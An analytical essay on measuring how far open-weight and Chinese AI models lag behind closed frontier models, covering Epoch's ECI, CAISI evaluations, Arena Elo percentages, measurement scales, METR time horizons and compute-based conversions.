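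The word "significantly" makes a large difference to the measured lag. ECI scores are estimates, so Epoch AI measures their uncertainty with a *bootstrap*. It draws benchmark results at random from its data, allowing repeats, until it has a set as large as the original, then recalculates every model's ECI from that set. It repeats this many times. Epoch AI counts an open-weight model as having caught up if it beats an earlier closed leader in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations, even if it loses in all the others.

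The average lag rises from four months to six under a stricter rule that requires the open-weight model's best estimate to be higher than the closed model's. The lenient rule is reasonable for testing whether the data exclude a tie, but less suitable for estimating the most likely lag, because poor measurement alone can make the lag look shorter. A new open-weight model with few test results has a very uncertain score, so it beats stronger models in more of the recalculations.

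The average score gap of 8 points (90 per cent interval 7 to 11) offers a rough check, because it needs no rule about ties. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that the frontier had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the frontier rises 8 points in 6.9 months, which is closer to the strict figure than to the lenient one.

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated the lag at 3.5 months, which it rounded to three in its headline. The estimate covered January 2023 to October 2025 and averaged over capability levels instead of days. It also treated near-ties as matches: DeepSeek-V2, with an ECI of 125, counted as having caught up with GPT-4, at 126, after about 14 months. The 90 per cent interval was 1.1 to 5.3 months. Because that interval includes the later estimate of four months, and the methods differ, the two estimates are poor evidence that open-weight models have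 fallen further behind.

Cloutier and colleagues use a different measure and reach a conclusion more favourable to open models. They divide the history of language models into three eras, each with its own benchmarks, and measure how long open models took to match the closed model that began each era. In the reasoning era, which began with o1-preview, open models took 8.5 months. In the current era of agents, they took 4.8 months if the model to match is Opus 4.5, and six if it is GPT-5.2. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era. But there are only three eras, and the time halves in the last step only if Opus 4.5 is the right starting point. GPT-5.2 scored higher on their own benchmarks, but they chose Opus 4.5 because experts credit it with making agents reliable.

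A follower can match a leader on several tests well before it matches the leader on average. DeepSeek's R1 passed o1-preview's level on individual benchmarks after 4.3 months, but on the composite score of Cloutier and colleagues, DeepSeek took 8.5 months to match o1-preview and did so with an updated version of R1.

### One model, several lags

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses a simpler statistical model than the ECI's, without a slope. For an AI model of capability θ and a task of difficulty δ, the probability of success is

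p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ))),

so a model whose capability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI gives equal weight to five fields (cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics), and fits trend lines to the American and Chinese frontiers. CAISI (2026) found DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about as capable as GPT-5, released eight months before it.

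On DeepSeek's own benchmarks, V4 Pro matches Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which implies a lag of about two months. CAISI's results agree with DeepSeek's on well-known public tests. In CAISI's evaluation, V4 Pro scored 90 per cent on the science test GPQA Diamond, against 91 for Opus 4.6, and 97 per cent on a set of competition mathematics problems, against 92. But on PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and Opus 4.6 scored 60. CAISI committed to its set of tests in advance, so it could not have picked them to make V4 Pro look bad.

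More estimates exist for Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which was released two months later. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compares it with closed models overall and separately on cybersecurity. The following table adds other assessments of the model and measures each lag up to GLM-5.2's release on 16 June 2026.

| Assessment | Comparable closed models | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai, coding | Between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 | 0.6 to 2.0 |
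| yaroslavvb, Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 |
| CAISI, cybersecurity | Opus 4.6 | 4.3 |
| CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 | 6.1 |
| UK AI Security Institute, cybersecurity | – | 4 to 7 |

The developer's own estimate of the lag is the shortest. CAISI accepts that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at coding, but measured it well below even Opus 4.6 on its unpublished software test. Cloutier and colleagues also matched GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.2, using a different set of tests, so six months is the best-supported figure in the table for general capability.

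Tests on which every recent model scores near the maximum are useless for measuring the lag. On one set of mathematics problems in CAISI's assessment, GLM-5.2 scored 97.8 per cent and the far stronger Mythos Preview 95.0, within the margin of error. This test alone would put GLM-5.2 ahead of the frontier. CAISI also ran the mathematics tests with an instruction that Z.ai had written for GLM-5.2. Without it, the scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower, a larger difference than the one between the two models.

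Estimates from later in 2026 mostly fall between six and seven months. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* says the best Chinese models match American models from six and a half months earlier, and ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives six to seven months. Barry's figure for GLM-5.3 on cybersecurity is in the same range. Tom's Hardware described it as the difference between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, but a backward-looking lag does not show how long Z.ai will need to match Opus 5.5.

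Mozilla's four months, from September, is the main exception. GLM-5.3 also looked close on the Artificial Analysis index, where it scored 60, three points behind Claude Opus 5 and seven ahead of GLM-5.2, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Artificial Analysis then revised the index. Its *Claude Opus 5 vs GLM-5.2* lists Opus 5 at 51 and GLM-5.2 at 39 on the new version, so the gap between them grew from 10 points to 12 although neither model changed.

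### Public and private tests

The largest known bias comes from tests that developers can see. Ihle's analysis of 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private, found lags of four to six months on the public ones and eight to ten on the private ones. Ihle set thresholds on each benchmark, usually every five percentage points, and measured the time between the first closed model crossing a threshold and the first open model crossing it. The two groups have no benchmark in common, yet the lag changes over time in much the same way in both. Public tests are therefore still informative about the lag, even if they understate it by roughly half.

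Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* reports that training for public tests is standard across the industry and that many companies buy training data for the benchmarks on which they trail. This shortens the measured lag only if followers do more of it than leaders. In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026) thinks that the best Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks because they want to appear close behind the leaders, but he rejects the claim that their progress is mostly overfitting. He also notes that the tasks the industry cares about change every 12 to 18 months. Followers can buy training material for established tasks such as coding, while closed companies are already moving into law, accounting and health care, where few good tests exist. The lag on today's benchmarks could therefore be much shorter than the lag on the work that customers will soon want.

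Private tests, by contrast, can overstate the lag. To keep their questions secret, evaluators often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, and a faulty installation lowers the models' scores. CAISI avoids this by running the models on its own servers, and checked its set-up by reproducing some of the developers' published results. It still found that V4 Pro lagged by eight months, so faulty hosting cannot explain the whole difference between public and private tests.

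The staircase is another source of error, because each record goes to the highest-scoring model and part of a record score is luck. Evaluators usually test more closed models than open ones, so closed models have more chances of a lucky early record, which lengthens the measured lag.

The comparisons also leave out how much computation each answer takes. K3's scores come from its most intensive setting, and thezvi notes that it typically generates many more tokens than Fable or Sol on similar tests. scaling01 thinks the ECI lags are too short, partly for this reason. With the same number of chips, a developer whose model needs more computation per task can run fewer copies of it.

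### Distillation

Distillation affects the measured lag when it improves a follower's tested skills more than its other skills. To detect this, scaling01 proposes comparing the follower's lag in ordinary coding with its lag in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. American companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests in those three fields, so a follower cannot easily copy those skills from the models' answers. A follower that relies on distillation should therefore lag further behind in these fields than in ordinary coding.

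K3 fits the prediction. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) reported that K3 performed significantly below the latest frontier models on cyber tasks, although it had come close to them on public leaderboards. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* names distillation as a possible reason.

The evidence from GLM-5.2 is mixed. scaling01 observes that GLM-5.2 only equalled Opus 4.5, a model 6.7 months older, on the UK institute's simulated networks, despite scoring close to Opus 4.8 on many of Z.ai's coding benchmarks. But CAISI found a shorter lag on cybersecurity (4.3 months) than overall (6.1 months), the opposite of what distillation should produce. Z.ai also chose the coding benchmarks, so training for public tests could explain the discrepancy equally well.

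In explaining how followers keep up, Lambert puts more weight on *training environments* than on distillation. These are simulated tasks on which developers train models by trial and error. A few leading American companies pay very high prices for new ones, and followers buy them later at a steep discount. ChinaTalk groups these methods with smuggled chips, published research and espionage under the name "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind a leader. It estimates that without them China would be 13 to 14 months behind instead of six to seven. On that estimate, drafting cuts the lag by about half, so the present lag is a poor measure of how fast Chinese developers could advance alone.

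### Models held back from release

Lags count from release dates, but developers finish models earlier. The lag between the completed models is

lag at completion = lag at release + leader's delay − follower's delay.

Frontier developers sometimes wait months to release a model after training it. Cloutier and colleagues report that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. For Mythos, they assume that training ended in mid-February 2026, 114 days before Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. If a follower released its models immediately, delays of this length would add roughly four to seven months to its lag. scaling01 suspects that much of K3's apparent catch-up arose because American companies held back their strongest models over cyber and biological risks and an uncertain legal position. Cloutier and colleagues reply that such delays cannot explain why followers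 now catch up faster, because long delays are not new and GPT-4's was longer than Mythos's.

Followers delay releases too. Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July but planned to publish its weights only on 27 July, so the lag is eleven days longer for people who want to download the model than for people who use Moonshot's service. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the cyber risk. When a developer withholds a model's weights, the developer's lag is shorter than the lag of open-weight models.

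## Which scale measures capability

To count the months between two models, an analyst only needs to know which model is better. Squaring every score or taking its logarithm doesn't change the order of the models, so it doesn't change the date on which the frontier passed a follower's level. This makes the lag unusually robust, but by itself it doesn't show the size of the gap. Points, percentages and multiples do describe size, but they depend on more than the order of the scores.

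### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

| Scale | What it fixes | Example | Gap claims it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Order | Finishing places in a race | "B is behind A", "B reached this level later" |
| Interval | Order and the size of differences | Degrees Celsius | "B is 8 points behind", "the gap has halved" |
| Ratio | Order, differences and a true zero | Kilograms, hours | "A has twice as much", "B is 3 per cent behind" |

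Temperature shows why a percentage needs a true zero. A room at 20 °C is ten degrees warmer than one at 10 °C, and 20 is 100 per cent more than 10. The same two rooms are at 68 and 50 degrees Fahrenheit, a difference of 36 per cent. They are at 293 and 283 kelvins, measured from absolute zero, a difference of 3.5 per cent. Only the kelvin percentage describes heat, because the other two depend mostly on where someone chose to put the zero.

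Analysts need only an ordinal scale to read lags off release dates. For fitted trends and forward-looking lags they need an interval scale, because these use rates of progress in points per year, and such a rate makes sense only if a point represents the same difference in capability everywhere on the scale.

A scale that measures one quantity well can also be useless for measuring another. Words per minute is a ratio scale of typing speed, but typing twice as fast does not make someone twice as good a novelist. Most measures of AI have this problem to some degree, even when their scores can be meaningfully subtracted or divided.

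### Percentages of an Arena rating

The 2.7 per cent gap that newspapers took from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) comes from Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those used in chess (Elo). In March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and the best Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed 2.0 Preview, had 1,464. The difference is 39 points, or 2.7 per cent of the lower rating.

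On the standard Elo scale, the chance that model A beats model B is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where d is A's rating minus B's. Only the difference appears in the formula, so Arena could add or subtract any number from all the ratings and every prediction would stay the same. If it subtracted 1,000, the two models would have 503 and 464 points, and the gap would be 8.4 per cent. If it subtracted 1,400, they would have 103 and 64, and the gap would be 61 per cent. The 2.7 per cent is therefore as arbitrary as a percentage of degrees Celsius.

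The 39-point gap corresponds to odds of 1.25 to 1, so voters should prefer the American model in about 56 comparisons out of 100, counting a tie as half a win. The next table converts the main gaps in Stanford's report in the same way.

| Comparison | Points | Stanford's percentage | Odds | Leader's share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed and open-weight, May 2023 | 174 | 15.2 | 2.7 | 73% |
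| Closed and open-weight, August 2024 | 7 | 0.5 | 1.04 | 51% |
| US and China, February 2025 | 5 | 0.4 | 1.03 | 51% |
| US and China, March 2026 | 39 | 2.7 | 1.25 | 56% |
| Closed and open-weight, March 2026 | 49 | 3.4 | 1.33 | 57% |

Stanford HAI also gives the last gap, 49 points, as 3.3 per cent elsewhere in the same chapter. The gap is 3.3 per cent of the higher rating and 3.4 per cent of the lower one.

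Odds, unlike ratings, have a true zero. A model's strength can be defined as 10^(rating/400). The odds between two models are then the ratio of their strengths, and a model with a strength of zero never wins. On this scale, the American model in the Arena figures could be described as 25 per cent stronger. A rating is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of a strength, so dividing one rating by another gives a ratio of two logarithms, which has no useful interpretation.

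This is consistent with the claim that the gap has shrunk. According to Fortune (2026), the best American model had more than 1,300 points in May 2023 and the best Chinese one fewer than 1,000. A difference of over 300 points implies that voters would have preferred the American model at least 85 times out of 100. The fall from 85 to 56 is large, and the scale allows the two figures to be compared.

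But the press reports make that change hard to see. Business Today wrote that Anthropic's model led "by just 2.7%" without naming the scale. The Next Web (2026) named the scale but compared the 2.7 per cent with a gap of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in 2023. The 2023 figures were differences between scores on other tests, so the comparison is not a reliable measure of how much the gap narrowed.

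The odds also describe only votes. If people mostly send Arena questions that both models answer well, the votes will split almost evenly, however far apart the models are on harder work. The odds can also exaggerate a gap. A chess program that never loses to a human has infinite odds, but few players would call it infinitely better at chess. Stanford HAI also questions the votes themselves, citing an analysis by Singh and colleagues (2025) which found that companies can improve their standing by testing variants privately and using data from Arena-style comparisons.

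### Percentages of a test score

Bloomberg Intelligence's percentages come from LiveBench test scores. The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* puts its gap at 6 per cent in June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the preceding year. Stanford's gap in March was 2.7 per cent of an Arena rating, and Bloomberg Intelligence's gap two months later was 9 per cent of a test score. These quantities are unrelated, so the larger figure in May does not show that the gap had widened since March.

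A test score has a true zero, since a model can get every answer wrong, so it is accurate to say that DeepSeek's 81.1 in October was 2.8 per cent below Anthropic's 83.4. It is equally accurate to say that DeepSeek's model lost 14 per cent more points than Anthropic's (18.9 against 16.6). A buyer who has to find and correct every mistake would probably care more about the second percentage.

Both percentages depend on the test as much as on the models. If LiveBench doubled in length by adding easy questions that both models answered correctly, the scores would rise to 90.6 and 91.7, and the 2.8 per cent gap would shrink to 1.3 per cent. If it instead removed 50 points' worth of questions that both models answer correctly, they would score 31.1 and 33.4 out of 50, and the gap would grow to 6.9 per cent. The number of easy questions changes the percentage gap without any change in the models,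 as the arbitrary choice of zero does for Arena ratings.

The Straits Times likened LiveBench to a test of human IQ. The comparison is apt, but it gives a reason to doubt the percentage, because psychologists chose 100 as the average IQ by convention, and nobody thinks a person with an IQ of 103 is 3 per cent more intelligent than average.

### The unit of the Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI is an attempt to escape this dependence on a single test. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put models and benchmarks on one scale, so that an analyst can compare two models that never took the same test. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

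score = σ(α(C − D)),  where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

This has the same form as CAISI's equation, with a slope α for each benchmark. C is the model's capability, which Epoch AI reports as its ECI, and D is the benchmark's difficulty. Epoch AI divides the curve into three regions. Models far below a benchmark's difficulty do no better than guessing, models far above it score close to 100 per cent, and scores change much with capability only in the region between. Epoch AI combines about 40 benchmarks of different difficulty, which keeps some of them in that middle region at any time.

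Apart from the slope, this is the Elo formula with a benchmark in place of the opponent. ECI points are harder to interpret because their effect on the odds depends on the benchmark's slope, whereas a 39-point Elo lead means the same odds at any level of the scale. Ten ECI points multiply the odds of success by 2.7 on a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, and by 7.4 on one with a slope of 0.2.

The scale's zero point is arbitrary, so the percentage difference between two scores depends on where it is set. When Epoch AI built a separate mathematics index, it gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150, to match the ECI, which makes GPT-5's score 15 per cent higher. If Epoch AI had chosen 30 and 50, GPT-5's score would be 67 per cent higher.

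Whether the intervals are sound is harder to determine. Epoch AI says that absolute values are meaningless but that the scale is linear, so a ten-point jump should in theory be equally "impressive" anywhere on it. This property comes from the choice of σ. The following table compares three steps in score that are equal on the logistic curve using two other measures, with the step from 50 to 73 per cent set to 1 in each.

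| Rise in score | Logistic curve | Cumulative normal curve | Percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 73% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 73% to 88% | 1 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| 88% to 95% | 1 | 0.80 | 0.31 |

The cumulative normal curve is also S-shaped, and statisticians use it for the same kind of test data. A developer that moved from 88 to 95 per cent would get a fifth less credit on that curve than on the logistic one. If the index counted percentage points, the developer would get less than a third of the credit it gets on the logistic curve.

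A badly wrong curve can show up as a poor fit to the data, because each model's single capability score has to fit its results on many benchmarks at once. But this check works only if every benchmark follows the same curve, stretched or shifted, and real benchmarks do so only approximately. If each benchmark could have a curve of its own shape, the data would determine the order of the models but not the distances between them.

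The choice of curve matters less for long trends than for short comparisons. The ECI has a correlation of about 0.97 with the models' plain rank order, so long trends would look similar under any reasonable curve. But most claims about the gap between a leader and a follower are short comparisons.

The selection of benchmarks is a more serious weakness. If new tests separate strong and weak models more sharply than old ones did, the slope α is meant to correct for this, but it can do so only if the assumed curve is right. Benchmarks published since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as earlier ones, and many of them test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. Developers began to train models for these skills in 2024, when the ECI's growth sped up. Some of the acceleration could therefore reflect a change in what the index measures.

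### Points and computation

For all its assumptions, the ECI has a fairly simple relationship to the resources that go into a model. *Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency. Suppose that the odds of success on a benchmark grow as a power of effective compute E:

odds = (E / E_b)^β,

where E_b is the effective compute at which a model scores 50 per cent. The logarithm of the odds is then β(ln E − ln E_b). This is the ECI equation again, with the logarithm of effective compute as the capability C. If that assumption holds, every tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of ECI points.

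Ho and colleagues made no assumption in their method about how capability depends on time or training compute, so the approximate linearity is a finding. Epoch AI has estimated that each year training compute grows about fourfold and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold, so effective compute grows about twelvefold. The ECI frontier has lately risen by 14 points a year. These rates imply a rise of about 13 points for every tenfold increase in effective compute. The estimates cover different periods, so 13 is a rough figure, but it is good enough to test against individual models in Epoch AI's table.

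| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Epoch AI's confidence | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Likely | 126.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | Confident | 142.2 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | Speculative | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Speculative | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | Likely | 146.5 |
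| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | Likely | 148.2 |

GPT-5 used an estimated 11 times as much training compute as Kimi K2.5. If both developers had been equally efficient, GPT-5 should have been almost 14 points ahead. It was 1.8 points ahead, which corresponds to only 1.4 times the effective compute. This implies that Moonshot got about eight times as much effective compute from each operation as OpenAI did.

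Part of that factor comes from the passage of time. Kimi K2.5 came out 173 days after GPT-5, and a threefold yearly gain in efficiency amounts to a factor of 1.7 over that period. This leaves a factor of about five. Distillation from stronger models and real differences in method could each account for some of it.

The speculative estimate for GPT-5 could also be wrong, as Epoch AI has much less information on the training compute of closed models, especially recent ones. If the true figure were three times lower, GPT-5 would have used about four times as much compute as Kimi K2.5 and should have led by more than seven points. If it were three times higher, the expected lead would be about 20 points. Either way, compute alone can't explain a lead of only 1.8 points, though the exact factor of eight is very uncertain.

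Comparing two models from the same company is cleaner. DeepSeek-V3.2 came six months after the updated R1, used about 5 per cent more training compute and scored 4.3 points higher. Almost all of that gain must come from something other than the scale of training. At 13 points per tenfold increase in compute, the gain equals a doubling of efficiency in half a year, or about fourfold a year. This rate agrees with the estimates of algorithmic progress by Ho and colleagues, which are higher than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them. The margins of error on the two DeepSeek scores overlap, so the agreement is encouraging but not conclusive.

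The gap between the leading closed and open-weight models averaged 8 points on the ECI in early 2026, or a factor of about four in effective compute under this conversion. The factor sounds larger, but both figures describe the same gap. A government should probably use the points if it wants to know how much better the closed models are, and should use the factor to work out how many more chips a follower needs.

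### The time horizon as a test score

The ECI has risen roughly linearly, while METR's time horizon has risen exponentially. The most sceptical view is that both show the same thing on different axes, and that neither axis measures capability itself.

Written as an equation, the curve that METR fits to each model's results is

P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t)),

where t is the time a task takes a person and h is the model's horizon. This has the same form as the ECI equation. The logarithm of the horizon stands where capability stood, and the logarithm of human working time stands where difficulty stood. The horizon that METR publishes is therefore the exponential of an ability score.

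METR gives every model the same tasks, so a model's ability score depends almost entirely on how many it completes. On METR's suite, each extra 6 percentage points of success has gone with roughly one doubling of the time horizon, so a rise from 50 to 62 per cent means the horizon has roughly quadrupled. The exponential growth in time horizon becomes an almost straight line when plotted as the percentage of tasks completed.

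Defenders of the horizon can reasonably reply that METR measured how difficulty rises with task length rather than assuming it. METR timed people on the tasks and found that models which complete somewhat more tasks can complete much longer ones. A test whose tasks differed little in length could not have produced the same curve.

The sceptic can accept the finding and attribute the exponential to the human timings. Suppose that the time people need rises exponentially with a task's difficulty, for instance doubling with each step. An AI model that gains one step every four months will then double its horizon every four months, although its ability rises by the same amount each time.

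Research on human testing supports this assumption. Completion times usually follow a lognormal distribution, which is symmetrical only on a logarithmic axis, and a more able person typically finishes in a constant fraction of the time a less able one needs. Similarly, METR's own engineers completed tasks from its code about ten times as fast as the people it had hired to do them. A "two-hour task" therefore takes two hours only for a particular kind of worker. This has little effect on a capability ratio, since workers who were uniformly twice as fast would halve every horizon and leave the ratios unchanged. But it weakens the case for treating twice the horizon as twice the ability.

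The most striking objection to treating capability as proportional to the time horizon is Claude Opus 4.6. On METR's revised estimates, the horizon rose by 426 minutes, from 293 for Opus 4.5 to 719 for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released ten weeks later. If capability were proportional to the horizon, this update would have been a greater advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. The result is less extreme at 80 per cent success, where the update would equal about 40 per cent of all earlier progress. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is also very imprecise.

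The objection applies to everything that grows exponentially, which weakens it. Each doubling adds as much as all previous growth, so any step longer than one doubling adds more than everything before it. People do not usually take this as proof that an economy or a population cannot grow exponentially. The example is persuasive only to someone who already believes that capability is a different kind of quantity from these.

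The relative size of the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 depends heavily on the axis. On the ECI, the score rose 5.4 points, from 149.9 to 155.3, which is a little under a quarter of the distance from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic axis, the time horizon rose by 1.3 doublings, about a fifth of the number between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5. These two fractions are close to each other, but the fraction for the time horizon on a linear axis is far from both.

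Epoch AI took logarithms of time horizons to test whether progress had sped up, not to establish the true unit of capability. It fitted eight curves to each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola that becomes infinite at a finite date, and compared how well each predicted later models. The straight line represented steady progress, which for the ECI meant a constant number of points a year. Without a logarithm, a time horizon that had doubled every seven months since 2019 would have counted as accelerating, although its doubling time had never changed. With the logarithm, Epoch AI could test whether the doubling time had become shorter.

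It found that reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as earlier ones, on the horizon as well as on the ECI. The two measures may share a flaw, however, so their agreement may not be independent confirmation of a real change. METR's suite combines very short software actions, roughly the easiest quarter of the tasks, with much longer tasks. A long task consists of many short actions, so a small improvement in each action produces a large improvement in the whole. Long tasks should therefore separate good models from slightly better ones more sharply than short tasks do. The horizon's trend steepens at about the time models exhausted the short tasks. The steeper slopes of recent benchmarks could have had the same effect on the ECI.

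Epoch AI's fourth measure, based on a programming test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. The sceptic would predict this, since WeirdML is a single test with no join between old and new tasks. Another explanation, from Epoch AI, is that developers have not trained their models for WeirdML's conditions, which allow only five attempts and no tools. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before the reasoning models. We therefore cannot tell from WeirdML whether the acceleration was real.

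### Hours, wages and value

A defender of the time horizon can concede most of this and still argue that the exponential is real, because people care about time rather than ability. Employers pay for work by the hour. If an AI model can take over tasks that are twice as long, each success saves twice the wages, regardless of how the model's underlying skill has changed.

Whether the total value doubles depends on how working hours are distributed across tasks of different lengths. Suppose tasks of one to two hours, two to four hours and four to eight hours each account for the same number of working hours in an economy. Each doubling of the horizon would then open up the same amount of work, and the value would rise in a straight line with the number of doublings. If longer tasks accounted for more of the hours, the value would rise faster. We can't tell from the horizon which case is closer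 to the truth, because METR chose its tasks to test models and did not try to reproduce the mix of work in the economy.

The limited evidence suggests a loose connection between the horizon and AI's practical effects. In METR's studies of software developers, AI tools at first slowed people down by about 20 per cent and later sped them up by about 20 per cent, with many caveats, while the frontier horizon rose from roughly one hour to five. A fivefold increase in the horizon went with a modest change in output, even in the field the horizon covers best. Conversely, many programmers changed how they work when coding agents became reliable enough, but the horizon's trend did not change unusually at that time.

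For these reasons, economic value may be the better unit. Money has a true zero, so statements such as "twice as much" and "3 per cent less" are legitimate. What a customer will pay for an upgrade shows what the upgrade is worth, though not how much more capable the model has become. Economic measures have their own faults, including subsidised prices and long delays between a capability and its use. They also measure something narrower than capability, since two models could earn the same revenue even if one were far more dangerous in the hands of a hacker.

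More specific measures avoid some of the difficulty. An official concerned about hacking can count incidents or look at the price of insurance against them, without deciding how many units of capability separate two models. A better general scale may also emerge. Temperature intervals that were equal on early mercury thermometers were not always equal on alcohol ones, and physicists resolved the discrepancy only once they had a theory of heat. AI researchers have no comparable theory yet, so every general scale of capability rests partly on convention.

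### Linear progress from exponential resources

The relationship between points and compute gives the critics of exponential language a positive case. If capability C rises with the logarithm of resources R, and resources grow exponentially at a rate g, then

C = a + k ln R = a + k ln R₀ + k g t.

The final term is proportional to time, so capability rises linearly. On this account, people who speak of exponential progress have confused resources with capability. Most benchmarks and everyday impressions fit linear improvement better than exponential improvement, and the time horizon is the main exception.

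The account also predicts that when spending grows more slowly, progress will slow in proportion to g but won't stop, because computer hardware keeps getting cheaper even when budgets level off. If growth in resources fell to a third of its present rate early in the 2030s, an improvement that now takes two and a half years would take about eight.

A follower that always has a quarter of the leader's effective compute therefore stays a constant number of points behind. At twelvefold yearly growth, the follower takes 6.7 months to cross that gap. If growth slowed to a third of that rate on a logarithmic scale, it would take 20 months. The reported lag would grow by more than a year even though the gap in points had not changed.

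AI's economic value and other effects may grow exponentially, as those who call progress exponential argue, but this is weak evidence about capability. Sales of almost any successful new product grow exponentially at first, including products that hardly improve. AI differs in that the product itself gets better when developers spend more on it.

A logarithmic compute axis can make progress look reassuringly steady by hiding how fast the required compute grows. When OpenAI introduced its o1 model, it published a chart in which accuracy on a mathematics competition rose smoothly with compute. The compute axis was logarithmic, so each equal gain in accuracy required several times as much compute as the one before. Similarly, GPT-3 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. These are equal steps on a logarithmic axis, but the second increase in compute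 was about 70 times as large as the first.

The best-known charts in the field make it even harder to see how much compute an improvement takes, because both of their axes are logarithmic. In OpenAI's 2020 research on *scaling laws*, a model's error in predicting text fell along a shallow straight line as compute increased. The error was proportional to compute to the power of −0.05, so halving it takes 2²⁰ (about a million) times as much compute, and reducing it by a tenth takes about eight times as much.

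A company may rationally keep paying for improvements that look tiny by this measure if the value of a model rises faster than its cost. A small reduction in error can be worth a great deal if it allows a model to do work it could not do before. In 2020 the largest training runs were also still small enough for companies to multiply their budgets many times over.

Leaders also need more compute than followers to reach the same capability. If efficiency triples each year, a follower can reach last year's frontier with a third of the compute that the leader needed. Over the same year, the leader has had to quadruple its training compute to maintain its pace. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for every level of capability by the same factor, so the ratio between the compute needed for one level and the next stays the same.

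## Why the same lag can look as if it is closing or widening

A follower can keep the same lag for years while one test shows it catching up and another shows it falling behind. Suppose that a model with a time horizon of h hours completes a task that takes a person d hours with probability

P(success) = h / (h + d).

A model succeeds half the time on a task as long as its horizon. The leader starts with a horizon of 4 hours and the follower with 1 hour, and both horizons double every four months. The follower needs two doublings to go from 1 hour to 4, so it is always eight months behind.

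| Month | Horizons (hours) | Difference (hours) | Success on one-hour tasks | Gap (points) | Success on 100-hour tasks | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 and 1 | 3 | 80.0% and 50.0% | 30 | 3.8% and 1.0% | 3 |
| 8 | 16 and 4 | 12 | 94.1% and 80.0% | 14 | 13.8% and 3.8% | 10 |
| 16 | 64 and 16 | 48 | 98.5% and 94.1% | 4 | 39.0% and 13.8% | 25 |
| 24 | 256 and 64 | 192 | 99.6% and 98.5% | 1 | 71.9% and 39.0% | 33 |

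After two years, the follower seems to have almost caught up on one-hour tasks but dropped far behind on 100-hour tasks. The difference between the horizons has grown 64-fold, but their ratio is still 4 and the lag is still eight months.

The success rates follow an S-shaped curve, so the gap between this pair peaks, at 33 points, when the leader's horizon is twice the length of the task and the follower's is half of it. The gap on one-hour tasks peaked four months before the first row of the table, while the gap on 100-hour tasks peaks in month 23.

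The formula is the curve that METR fits to its results, with the slope β set to 1. With that slope, a model's horizon at 80 per cent success is a quarter of its horizon at 50 per cent. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR found that 80 per cent horizons were between a sixth and a quarter as long as 50 per cent ones, so the example's curve is at the steep end of that range.

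Real tasks also follow the curve less neatly. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. It found that difficulty hardly changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, and rises almost steadily elsewhere. A leader with a 20-minute horizon and a follower with a 5-minute one would therefore be much closer in ability than the pair in the example, although both pairs' horizons differ by a factor of 4.

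### Easy and hard tests

Real models with an eight-month lag show a similar spread. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind the frontier, scoring it at 800 points on its capability scale and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. Each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds should be about 12.5 times as high. Yet the two models were level on some of CAISI's tests.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Gap (points) |
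|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 (competition mathematics) | 96% | 96% | 0 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 100% | 97% | 3 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 81% | 74% | 7 |
| PortBench (software) | 78% | 44% | 34 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity) | 71% | 32% | 39 |

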